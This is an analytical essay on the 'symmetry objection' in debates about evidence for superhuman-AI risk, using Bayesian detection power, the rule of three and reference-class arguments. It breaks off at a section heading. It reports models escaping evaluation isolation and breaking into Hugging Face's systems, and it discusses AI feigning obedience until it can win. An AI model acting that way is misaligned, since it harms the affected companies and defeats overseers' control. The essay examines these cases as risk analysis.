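# The symmetry objection to demands for evidence of AI risk

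## What the symmetry objection says

Many skeptics say that predictions of a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence deserve no weight until someone produces empirical evidence for them. The symmetry objection is that the same demand counts just as much against confidence that advanced AI will be safe. Nobody has ever observed a machine more capable than humans, so nobody has observed one staying under human control.

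In this debate, superhuman AI means AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets a similar threshold in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where AI must match or beat a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman only at Go. An AI system is under control when people can correct it, restrict it or shut it down, and it does not act against them on a large scale. This standard is modest, since a system can make mistakes quite often and still meet it.

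By late 2026 the best AI systems outperformed most experts in some fields, especially mathematics, but not in all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose lectures appear in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), expected AI to surpass the best humans at almost everything soon. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that superintelligence "is arriving", which implies that it had not yet arrived.

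### The demand and the reply

Some skeptics demand stricter evidence than others, and the difference matters. El Louadi (2025) makes a strict demand in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He checks the classic story of an AI catastrophe against the record of 2023–2025 and finds none of its ingredients: no AI that keeps improving itself without human help, no strategic awareness, and no misalignment (an AI pursuing something other than what its makers intended) that is both lethal and beyond repair. He acknowledges the common reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but he thinks sixty years of absence should still move people toward skepticism.

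Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for less in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book predicts that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill every human. Barnett and his co-writers concede that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They want a theory that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about the systems people already use, and they say the book doesn't contain one. A third kind of skeptic looks to expert agreement. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, advises laypeople to be strongly skeptical of any predictive model without academic consensus behind it, and counts a well-known forecast of superhuman AI among such models.

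The best-known illustration of the reply is about the coronavirus. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 essay answering the economist Tyler Cowen. In early 2020, people worried that the new virus from Wuhan could spread between humans. As Alexander tells it, doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and told everyone to relax because there was no evidence of such spread. The virus then spread between humans. If anyone had asked the doctors beforehand for evidence that it could *not* spread this way, Alexander says, they would have answered that they needed none because this was the null hypothesis (the assumption of no effect from which a statistical test starts).

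Alexander's doctors are a composite, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did use the phrase. Its *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a notice dated 12 January, reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". WHO repeated this on Twitter two days later. By 22 January, a WHO mission had found evidence of human-to-human transmission in Wuhan.

Two details complicate the story, and both matter for the AI case. First, the January notice did contain a little evidence against spread between people: no health workers had fallen ill, and the cases seemed to go back to one seafood market. Second, WHO's archived timeline shows that on 14 January, the day of the tweet, its technical lead said at a press briefing that limited spread between people might already have happened, mainly within families, and that this would be no surprise after SARS, MERS and other respiratory infections. Business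 Insider reported that a mid-ranking official had the tweet posted out of concern that such warnings went beyond the findings from China. Working from the same data, the official reported that spread had not yet been shown, while the technical lead made a best guess based on related viruses, which turned out to be right.

### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the objection runs as follows:

1. A claim about superhuman AI deserves confidence only if it has empirical support.
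2. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI under control.
3. So confidence that superhuman AI would be safe fails the same test as confidence that it would be dangerous.

Step 1 is the skeptic's premise. The objector uses it to show what it implies and need not believe it. Step 2 is hard to dispute, because no superhuman AI exists. For the same reason, nobody has observed one out of control. The symmetry consists only of this lack of observations on both sides.

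The weak point is step 3, which follows only if "empirical support" means direct observation of superhuman systems. El Louadi comes close to that reading when he lists "none observed" for superintelligence misalignment in his table of risks. The objection works well against him, because nobody has observed superintelligence alignment either.

The symmetry objection is much weaker against Barnett and his co-writers, who never asked for direct observation and have indirect evidence of their own. Cars, planes and electricity became safer because people built them, watched them fail and fixed the faults. Language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became far more obedient to their users in the same way, as OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another forum post, describes this expectation of steady testing and repair as what unites skeptics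 who agree on little else.

A skeptic who loosens step 1 like this escapes the objection as it stands, but must then accept indirect evidence of danger as well as of safety. Experiments on weaker systems, analogies and tested theories all become admissible, whichever side they support. The skeptic's own theory must meet the same standard, by giving some reason to think that a method that works on systems people can check will keep working on systems they can't. Barnett and colleagues respond that they expect AI to pass through a long middle period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can, and that they expect people to use that period to notice and correct problems. That may be right, but it is a forecast about machines nobody has built, and the demand for evidence was supposed to apply to claims of that kind.

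The objection also applies to people who look to academic consensus. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that experts disagree enormously about whether AI threatens human survival over the next few decades. Anyone who distrusts the alarming forecasts because experts lack consensus has the same reason to distrust the reassuring ones.

The objection also assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI, but much skepticism is about whether anyone will. A critic quoted in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an exchange from January 2026, starts from a very low probability that such AI arrives in any given decade and asks for evidence before raising it. Much of El Louadi's paper is also about whether it will arrive. Someone who thinks superhuman AI won't exist hasn't claimed that people would control it, so they need a different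 answer.

The symmetry objection does not imply that catastrophe is likely, or that safety and catastrophe are equally probable, though readers on both sides mistake it for the second claim. Two claims can both lack a direct record and still differ hugely in probability. In an earlier essay, *The phrase no evidence is a red flag*, Alexander gives the example of King Henry VIII's spleen. Probably nobody ever examined him for one, and certainly no journal has published on the matter, but general knowledge about human bodies makes it obvious that he had one. Steps 1 to 3 do not address whether any general knowledge similarly settles the question for superhuman AI, or in which direction. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction doesn't come from the symmetry either; he says it comes from having thought about the question a lot.

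So the objection shows only that "there is no evidence of danger" does not justify concluding "it is safe". It does not make danger or safety any more likely.

### Who has made it, and in what form

Hardly anyone states the objection as barely as that. Those who press it usually add something, and the additions do much of the work.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, observes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that computer scientists normally show that a problem is not unsolvable before they spend resources on it. To the best of his knowledge, nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the problem of controlling AI is solvable in principle, let alone in practice. He repeated the point in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the 2024 release in which the publisher Taylor & Francis announced his book on the subject. He asks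 there why so many researchers assume that the problem is solvable when "there is no evidence for that, no proof", and says they should show that it can be solved before they set out to build a controlled AI.

This asks for more than the symmetry can deliver. The skeptic wanted empirical evidence, and Yampolskiy wants evidence or proof that control is possible, by a standard under which partial safety counts for nothing where human survival is at stake. Few technologies would pass. There is a trap in the wording as well. The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says* carried his claim in its headline, and many readers will have taken it to mean that AI cannot be controlled. Alexander's complaint about the coronavirus reports was exactly this, that "no evidence" may mean "nobody has checked" or "we know it's false", and the reader can't tell which. His remedy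 is to write "no evidence either way", which would suit the headline too. (Yampolskiy does also hold that no controllable design exists, but he argues for that separately.)

Bengio adds an argument about the stakes. In conversations about AI safety, he had met many arguments for what he calls a "no worry" conclusion. He responds that people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and that the arguments he hears mostly fall far short of it. He says nobody has a method that demonstrably controls even today's general-purpose systems, let alone assurance that such a method would work on superhuman ones, though he allows that someone may find one. Bengio therefore doesn't treat the two sides symmetrically. He thinks there is already a compelling basic case for danger, and he sets a higher bar for the reassuring claim because an error there would do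 much more harm. A skeptic who accepts the symmetry can still reject both of those premises.

Nielsen comes closest to the plain version of the objection. He finds the current arguments for and against the risk about equally poor, and blames the difficulty of the problem more than the people working on it. He still believes the risk is real, which shows that the symmetry alone does little to settle whether it is.

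Later versions of the objection mostly take the form of a question or a research standard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) lists as open questions whether anyone can design a superintelligent AI that acts on its own and is assuredly safe, and, if so, whether the assurance could ever be more than probabilistic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats a claim of safety as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. By that standard, a system that behaves well in 99.9% of cases has not passed, because the claim was meant to rule out the remaining 0.1%. In *AI*, a newspaper column of September 2026, Rafizadeh writes that there is no evidence that a superintelligent AI has developed hostile ambitions, but asks whether people can reliably determine what a system more capable than themselves will do.

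In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had bypassed their isolation, reached the internet and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some months earlier, Bengio had said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that empirical evidence was starting to appear for several concerns that had been only theoretical until that year. None of this is an observation of superhuman AI, so there is still no direct evidence about it. But it does make the strict form of the skeptic's demand look dated. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that no strategic misalignment had appeared, and a critic would now have to argue about whether the Hugging Face break-in counts.

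### Two burdens of proof

Disputes over the symmetry objection often turn into disputes over who has the burden of proof, and that phrase covers two different duties.

In steps 1 to 3, the burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for what one asserts, whether one is affirming a claim or denying it. If one colleague says that the 8:15 train isn't running and another insists that it is, it is fair to ask both how they know. Someone who says "I have no idea" has no such duty, because they have asserted nothing about the train.

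The burden of proof on an action is the duty to show that it is acceptably safe before taking it. A man who wants to serve his guests wild mushrooms he has picked has to make sure they are edible, and the guests don't have to prove they are poisonous. If nobody at the table can tell, the lack of evidence either way is a poor reason to serve them.

Much of the public argument shifts between the burden of proof for a claim and the burden of proof for an action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, supported a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which concerns the action. So does Bengio's remark, quoted by 80000_Hours (2026)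 in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. A person can say that without claiming that the bad outcome is likely. Barnett and his co-writers instead start with the claim. They argue that it lacks support and conclude that it is a poor basis for public policy, as if whoever has to prove the claim must also justify the action. Yampolskiy argues in the opposite direction, from the missing proof of control to the view that nobody should develop such AI without one.

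Each of these steps from belief to action needs a premise about who must show what before building, which the symmetry objection does not provide. It is also not obvious that caution should be the default. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe, but warns that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire.

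## What can be inferred when no superhuman AI has been observed

Probability theory gives an exact account of what a lack of observations is worth. The tool is Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief in a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

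Nobody has seen a superhuman AI break free of human control, but nobody has built one either. The absence of escapes therefore had probability 1 whether or not a superhuman AI would stay under control, so it doesn't change the odds that one would escape if built. An optimist's prior of 1% and a pessimist's prior of 90% both stay where they were. For the same reason, the fact that nobody has seen a superhuman AI behave well doesn't change the odds either.

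The sixty years without superhuman AI that El Louadi cites are evidence about how hard it is to build, but hardly about whether people could control it once it was built, because those years would have looked much the same either way.

### When silence is evidence

Finding nothing is sometimes informative. Tuzet (2015), writing about legal argument, warns against confusing the absence of evidence with the negative evidence that a test provides. Before police search a house, they know nothing about whether there is a gun in it. If they search it and find no gun, they have some evidence that there isn't one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

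Detection power measures how good the search was. It is the chance that a danger would have shown itself in the observations made, if it were real. Write p for the prior probability of danger and d for the detection power. If the danger is real, it stays hidden with probability 1−d, so the chance that it is real and also hidden is p(1−d). If there is no danger, there is nothing to see, and the chance of that is 1−p. The probability of danger after no sign of it is the first number as a share of the two together:

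p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)]

| Prior probability of danger | After silence, d = 0 | After silence, d = 0.5 | After silence, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% |

If d = 0, the observations had no chance of exposing the danger, so they should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. This is the situation the symmetry objection describes. Lowering a skeptic's estimate from 10% to 1.1% would take observations that had a 90% chance of exposing the danger if it were real. Even those observations would leave a convinced pessimist with an estimate close to 50%.

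The formula assumes that a safe system never sets off the alarm. If safe systems set it off 20% of the time, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety. With a 10% prior and d = 0.5, the probability that the system is dangerous falls to 6.5% instead of 5.3%.

Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance ("it's true, because nobody has shown that it's false") as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions of it are good reasoning and that the textbook examples are merely weak. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares believing in ghosts because nobody has proved that they don't exist with believing that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The second argument is reasonable if somebody ran tests in which a toxic drug would have produced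 toxic effects.

Hahn and colleagues also asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate how convinced a listener should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments for a positive conclusion scored only slightly higher on average than arguments for a negative one (4.5 against 4.3). Whether the evidence came from a reliable source mattered far more (5.6 against 3.2). These ratings can't settle what people ought to believe, but they suggest that ordinary reasoners have little objection to negative evidence as such and care mostly about its source.

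Another of their examples concerns a staff picnic. Someone asks whether Smith is coming, and the organizer answers that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. That answer is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it settles the matter if everybody has. "Nobody has shown that superhuman AI can't be controlled" has the same form as the organizer's answer, and so does Yampolskiy's complaint that nobody has shown it can be. Each is evidence only to the extent that somebody would probably have found such a demonstration by now if one were possible.

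The absence of observations can also mislead badly when the method of looking is unlikely to detect the thing in question. Cummings (2002) recounts an example from BSE, or mad cow disease. Thousands of cattle incubating the disease without clinical signs are thought to have entered the human food chain. An inspector who looked only for visibly sick animals could not have caught them. Researchers later linked such cattle to a new fatal brain disease in people.

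The detection power, d, of experience with AI so far depends on which danger one has in mind. If every capable AI turned openly on its users, people would have noticed by now. If an AI turns on people only once it is strong enough to win, then watching systems that are too weak to win reveals very little. Suppose someone divides a 10% prior equally between these two dangers, with d = 0.9 for the open kind and d = 0 for the hidden kind. If no AI has been seen turning on people, the probability of the open danger drops from 5% to 0.5%, that of the hidden danger rises from 5% to 5.2%, and the total falls to 5.8%.

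Skeptics may find it too convenient that nobody can refute a danger that nobody could have seen. They have a point, but it doesn't make the danger improbable. The absence of observations also gives the danger almost no support, so any probability assigned to it, whether 5% or 50%, must be based on something else.

A real sign of danger would usually change people's beliefs more than the absence of one does. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from a 50% prior, a positive result from a better-than-chance test is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever the test's false-alarm rate is lower than its miss rate. For example, if a test catches half of all dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 50% to 91%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 34%.

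### How much a clean record can prove

If superhuman systems existed and people had tried some without mishap, how many such trials would it take to show that the systems were safe?

If a system fails with probability f in each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1−f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f = 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be more than 95%. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, under which no failures in n independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications.

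*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the standard example, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave in 1983. A contrast agent that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacted to it. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the new agent's risk was still 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. To show with the rule alone that the new agent was no worse than the old, doctors would have needed about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

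No superhuman AI has been observed, so the number of trials, n, is 0. The probability of seeing no failures in zero trials is 1 whatever the failure rate, so the data can't rule out any rate from 0% to 100%. Someone with no other information about the subject would have to agree with the symmetry objection.

People usually do know something else. The figure 3/n is an upper bound, and reading it as a best guess can be a serious mistake. Using a prior based on the old contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues conclude from the same 167 patients that the risk is below 0.11% with 95% probability, with a best estimate of 0.022%. They had a personal interest in the problem, because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the best estimate of the false-alarm rate, the chance that she was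 ill is 5.3%. Cautiously assuming the highest rate that the rule of three allows makes the illness look less likely, at 1.8%. People who watch AI systems for signs of danger could make the same mistake. If they overestimate the rate of false alarms, they will underestimate the chance that the first alarm is real.

Even when there are systems to test, confirming a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with a single unit would have to wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 units, they would wait 114 years.

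The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli also looked at whether testing and repair could solve the problem, which bears directly on the optimism of Barnett and his co-writers. In an earlier experiment, six rounds of bug fixes had cut one program's failure rate from 98% per input to under 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that rate of improvement and found that the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 bugs were fixed, but that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Repair starts quickly but becomes very slow as faults get rarer, because somebody has to see a fault before fixing it.

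It would be unfair to hold AI to the standard of flight computers without justification, since a system can make many mistakes and still be under control. But even a much looser standard would be hard to meet by trials alone. To show that at most one superhuman system in 1,000 would escape control, people would need to run 3,000 of them without any escaping. They would have to take the risk 3,000 times before they could show it was that low.

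None of this implies that the flight software is bad. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) says that engineers might well reach such reliability by following the best design practices, but wouldn't know it until the software had been used a very great deal. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denies that they had set any fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made it feasible to run far more simulated tests, and the doubt had moved to other questions, such as whether the simulation could be trusted.

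Millions of harmless conversations with a chatbot put a very tight bound on how often it does harm in similar conversations, but no bound on what a more capable system would do with opportunities the chatbot never had.

### Evidence from weaker systems

Most of the confidence in AI safety comes from such records. These records may not apply to superhuman AI, but there is a standard way to include that uncertainty in the estimate.

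Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That number holds only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, and attributes most of the upper bound on that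 risk to the chance that the safety assessment was wrong.

Now take a good record from weaker AI systems. Say that it carries over to superhuman AI with probability 0.8, in which case the risk is only 0.1%. If it doesn't carry over, people are back where they started, with a prior of 10%. Then:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.08% + 2% ≈ 2.1%

The record therefore cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was, but about 96% of the remaining risk comes from the case in which the record doesn't carry over. More good behavior by weaker systems would barely lower the total, because even a perfect record, implying no risk at all if it carries over, would leave 2%. Better reasons for thinking that the record carries over would lower the total much more. If they raised the probability that it does from 0.8 to 0.95, the total would fall to 0.6%.

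These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a good way to measure the 0.8. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Those were mostly slips by careful people using established methods. An inference from existing AI to a kind that nobody has built seems less reliable, so a 20% chance of failure doesn't seem too high.

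Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second, independent argument. If each of two independent arguments for carrying over had a 20% chance of failing, both would fail only 4% of the time, and the risk in the example would fall to 0.5%. The difficulty is making sure the arguments are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Two arguments that an AI is safe could easily share a fault too, for instance if both assume that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well when nobody is checking.

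The same calculation applies to evidence from weaker systems. AI systems have broken rules and escaped restrictions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, and researchers have tested how far weaker overseers can manage more capable models. If someone concludes that the risk is 50% if this evidence carries over, then with the same 0.8 probability that it does and the same 10% prior, the total risk is 42%. Someone who puts the risk at 99% if the evidence carries over ends up at 81%, which raises the chance that things go well from 1% to 19%.

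Doubt about whether evidence from today's AI applies to superhuman AI weakens any extreme risk estimate, high or low, much more than a moderate one. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% because today's chatbots are obedient has the same problem as someone who puts it at 99% because today's models sometimes cheat. Ord and colleagues likewise say that their method raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

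Good and bad behavior need not be equally likely to carry over to more capable systems. A pessimist can argue that a capable system has more reason and more ability to pretend to obey, so good behavior is a less reliable guide than bad behavior. An optimist can argue that weak systems often misbehave because they have misunderstood something, and that a more capable system would misunderstand less. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither follows from the lack of observations, so anyone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to one kind of behavior carrying over and 0.3 to the other has to argue for the difference.

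### Whether ignorance means 50%

If the lack of a record means that the estimate depends entirely on the prior, one option is to set the prior at 50%, because nobody knows the answer. Alexander proposes 50% for cases of total uncertainty in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He says that a person asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should answer 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number must be relying on something besides their ignorance.

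Assigning equal probability to every outcome gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided, even when the evidence about AI is the same. If the only two outcomes are that superhuman AI stays under control or that it doesn't, the chance of losing control is 50%. But loss of control could be split into two outcomes, one in which the system resists correction but otherwise leaves people alone, and one in which it acts against them on a large scale. Each of the three outcomes then gets a third, so the chance of losing control is 67%. If the good outcome is split instead, according to whether a company, a government or an international body is in charge, loss of control is one of four outcomes and its chance is 25%.

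Restricting 50% estimates to yes-or-no questions doesn't help. If superhuman AI has a 50% chance of staying under control and a 50% chance of acting against people on a large scale, those two outcomes take up the whole 100%. That leaves no probability for an AI that resists correction but does no harm, which is surely possible.

Alexander recognizes this problem in someone else's reasoning but not in his own. In the same essay, he imagines a giant alien starship approaching Earth and a commentator who lists a hundred things it might do, one of which is killing everyone, and concludes that the risk is 1%. Alexander objects that nobody has any reason to think the hundred scenarios are equally probable. His objection is correct, and it applies equally to a list of two scenarios.

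Someone who says "50%, because nobody knows" could also hold any of several different priors, which lead to different estimates once evidence arrives. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to express ignorance about a failure rate, and Winkler and colleagues show that these can give very different estimates when nobody has seen a failure. Before any trial, each gives a 50% chance that the first trial fails. After ten trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 8.3% under the prior that treats all failure rates as equally probable, 4.5% under another popular prior, and about 0.1% under a prior that puts nearly all its weight on "always fails" and "never fails".

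Alexander himself doesn't use 50% for AI. He offers the rule as a challenge to people like Cowen, who conclude from radical uncertainty that the risk is remote, and it works well enough for that purpose. Anyone who puts the risk at 1% must know something, or think they do, and that applies to 50% as well.

With no direct record of superhuman AI, the prior can affect a risk estimate more than everything else together. Two people might accept the same record from weaker systems, agree that it carries over to superhuman AI with probability 0.8, and agree that the risk is 0.1% if it does. If it doesn't, each falls back on their prior. The one with a prior of 1% then arrives at an overall risk of about 0.3%, and the one with a prior of 50% arrives at about 10%. They could agree about every observation anyone has made of AI and still disagree about the risk, because their priors differ. Those priors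 depend largely on which past cases they think superhuman AI resembles.

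## Whether safety can be assumed until danger is shown

Many skeptics treat safety as the default that people should accept until somebody demonstrates a danger, without picking a set of past cases to start from. They have several arguments for this, some much better than others.

### "No danger" as the null hypothesis

A researcher testing a new headache pill starts with the null hypothesis that it does nothing. She gives the pill to some patients and a dummy pill to others, then calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one she found would come up if the pill did nothing. If that is less than 5% of the time, she rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise she keeps it, but she hasn't shown that the pill does nothing. With only six patients, she would probably have kept it even if the pill worked.

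Assuming at first that a candidate drug has no effect makes sense because most candidates fail. Alexander says in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. A skeptic can argue the same way about catastrophe. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, on all sorts of grounds, and no society could act on every warning. Ignoring such predictions until evidence arrived would have been right every time so far.

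In both examples, though, the null hypothesis is plausible because of what we know about similar cases, not because of the rules of statistics. The skeptic still has to say which cases superhuman AI resembles.

"Superhuman AI stays under control" is also an odd null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is normally that nothing happens, but this one is that people will succeed, and keep succeeding, at the difficult task of supervising and correcting a system more capable than themselves. Engineers don't assume by default that a bridge will hold and wait for a collapse to show otherwise.

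In a drug trial, the null hypothesis that the drug doesn't work also protects patients, because the drug stays off the market until the data overturn that hypothesis. If the null for AI were "no danger", the untested product would go ahead until somebody proved harm. In a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is no worse than an old one, the null is instead that the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. So statistics doesn't require the null to be harmlessness. Researchers choose the null, often by asking which mistake would be worse.

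"Control is unproven" describes the current evidence, so it is true today whatever superhuman AI turns out to be like. It doesn't tell anyone how likely control is, which makes it no better a null hypothesis than "control holds". The competing hypothesis is "control fails", and there is no special reason to make that the null either. It also assumes a good deal about what the AI would try to do and what it could get away with. With no superhuman AI to test, no result can reject whichever hypothesis a person starts with, and it is easy to mistake that for evidence in its favor.

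A skeptic would do better to take "no difference" as the null hypothesis, meaning that AI above human level will behave as AI below it does. This resembles the null hypotheses scientists use. But it assumes that the record of weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and that record has included disobedience since the Hugging Face break-in.

### The record of past inventions

History seems to offer the similar cases the skeptic needs. In a 2023 essay that Alexander quotes at length, Cowen observes that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. He adds that people could have talked themselves out of using fire, and that it was good they didn't. He regards a catastrophe from AI as one distant possibility among many and thinks society should "take the plunge".

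He also argues that thoughtful people become alarmed because destroying is easier than creating. A story of destruction is therefore easy to tell, while nobody can describe in advance how a transformed society would work. On his account, anyone who reasons about the future from scratch will grow more pessimistic the longer they go on. If long reflection produces pessimism whether or not the danger is real, then the pessimism of people who have reflected for a long time is weak evidence of danger.

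But that is only a reason to discount the pessimists' arguments. It doesn't determine what probability to return to afterwards, and Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 5–10% or 33%. Cowen also accepts that people can predict a technology's short-term effects, if imperfectly, and many warnings about AI are short-term predictions. An engineer can predict that a particular reactor design will melt down without foreseeing the whole future of energy.

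Alexander tries to turn the appeal to history into a count. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. By his other count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, so the rate is about 100%. Each rate depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that AI supposedly belongs to. Readers of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and say it is better not to play because neither side can win.

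The choice of reference class can affect the estimate more than anything else. If all failure rates are considered equally probable beforehand, a hundred inventions without an extinction leave the next one with about a 1% chance of causing it. If a dozen successor species out of a dozen displaced their predecessors, the next successor has a 93% chance of doing the same. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and thinks there is a 10% chance it belongs with the species, should therefore estimate the risk at about 10%. Even someone who is 99% sure should estimate it at 1.9%, nearly twice the risk based on the inventions alone.

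Alexander's dozen examples are weaker than they look. No australopithecine created its successors in the way that engineers create AI. Nor did every successor wipe out its predecessor. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both lived in East Africa for several hundred thousand years, and some ancestral species may have evolved into their descendants. Alexander mainly wants to show how easily an opponent can produce a contrary class, which doesn't require the history to be exact, but giving the species class much weight does.

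People don't have to choose a reference class by taste, because a pattern deserves trust in a new case when whatever caused it is still at work there. *So Far*, an essay on unfriendly AI, distinguishes surface generalizations from deep ones. "Living standards keep rising" is a surface generalization. If a telescope showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, that trend would be no reason to expect a miss, because gravity would work as it always has. Physicists likewise expect carbon dioxide to raise temperatures beyond anything local thermometers have recorded, because they know how carbon dioxide behaves.

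Surely part of the reason the hundred inventions left humanity alive is that none of them could resist correction. People could stop a printing press, and when a boiler exploded, they could design a safer one. If that is what kept people safe, the record has little bearing on a machine that can plan around attempts to stop it.

The same test counts against the comparison with species. Natural selection shaped species such as *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* to survive and reproduce, not to be useful to each other, and they probably competed for the same food and territory. Developers train AI to be useful, so a skeptic can fairly say that the cause of those displacements is missing in the case of AI. The pessimist then has to show that training can still produce something that competes with people. This disagreement is more useful than the one about base rates because experiments on existing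 AI can provide evidence about it.

Lists of past inventions are also subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some selection. In the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that Socrates opposed writing and that people once thought passengers couldn't breathe on a train going 50 km/h. Those alarms were wrong, but he had picked them for that reason. Someone else could list asbestos, leaded petrol and passenger airships. A sample made up only of technologies that turned out safe can't show whether people generally overestimate the dangers of new technologies.

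The count of a hundred inventions avoids this version of the bias, since it can include asbestos, which didn't kill humanity either, but it is subject to another version. In November 2025, in a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the policy analyst Dean Ball said that there was still no persuasive evidence for how extinction would mechanically happen. Tegmark, a professor at MIT, replied that of course nobody had seen an extinction yet, or they wouldn't be there talking. Because only survivors can do the counting, anybody who counts the inventions that killed everyone will get zero, however dangerous inventions are.

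Humanity's survival is still some evidence. If inventions often came close to ending humanity, several would probably have killed a third or half of it, and survivors could have counted those. No invention has killed that large a share. This is decent evidence that inventions in general rarely come close to ending humanity, but it leaves open whether superhuman AI would behave like other inventions.

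### Safety that comes with maturity

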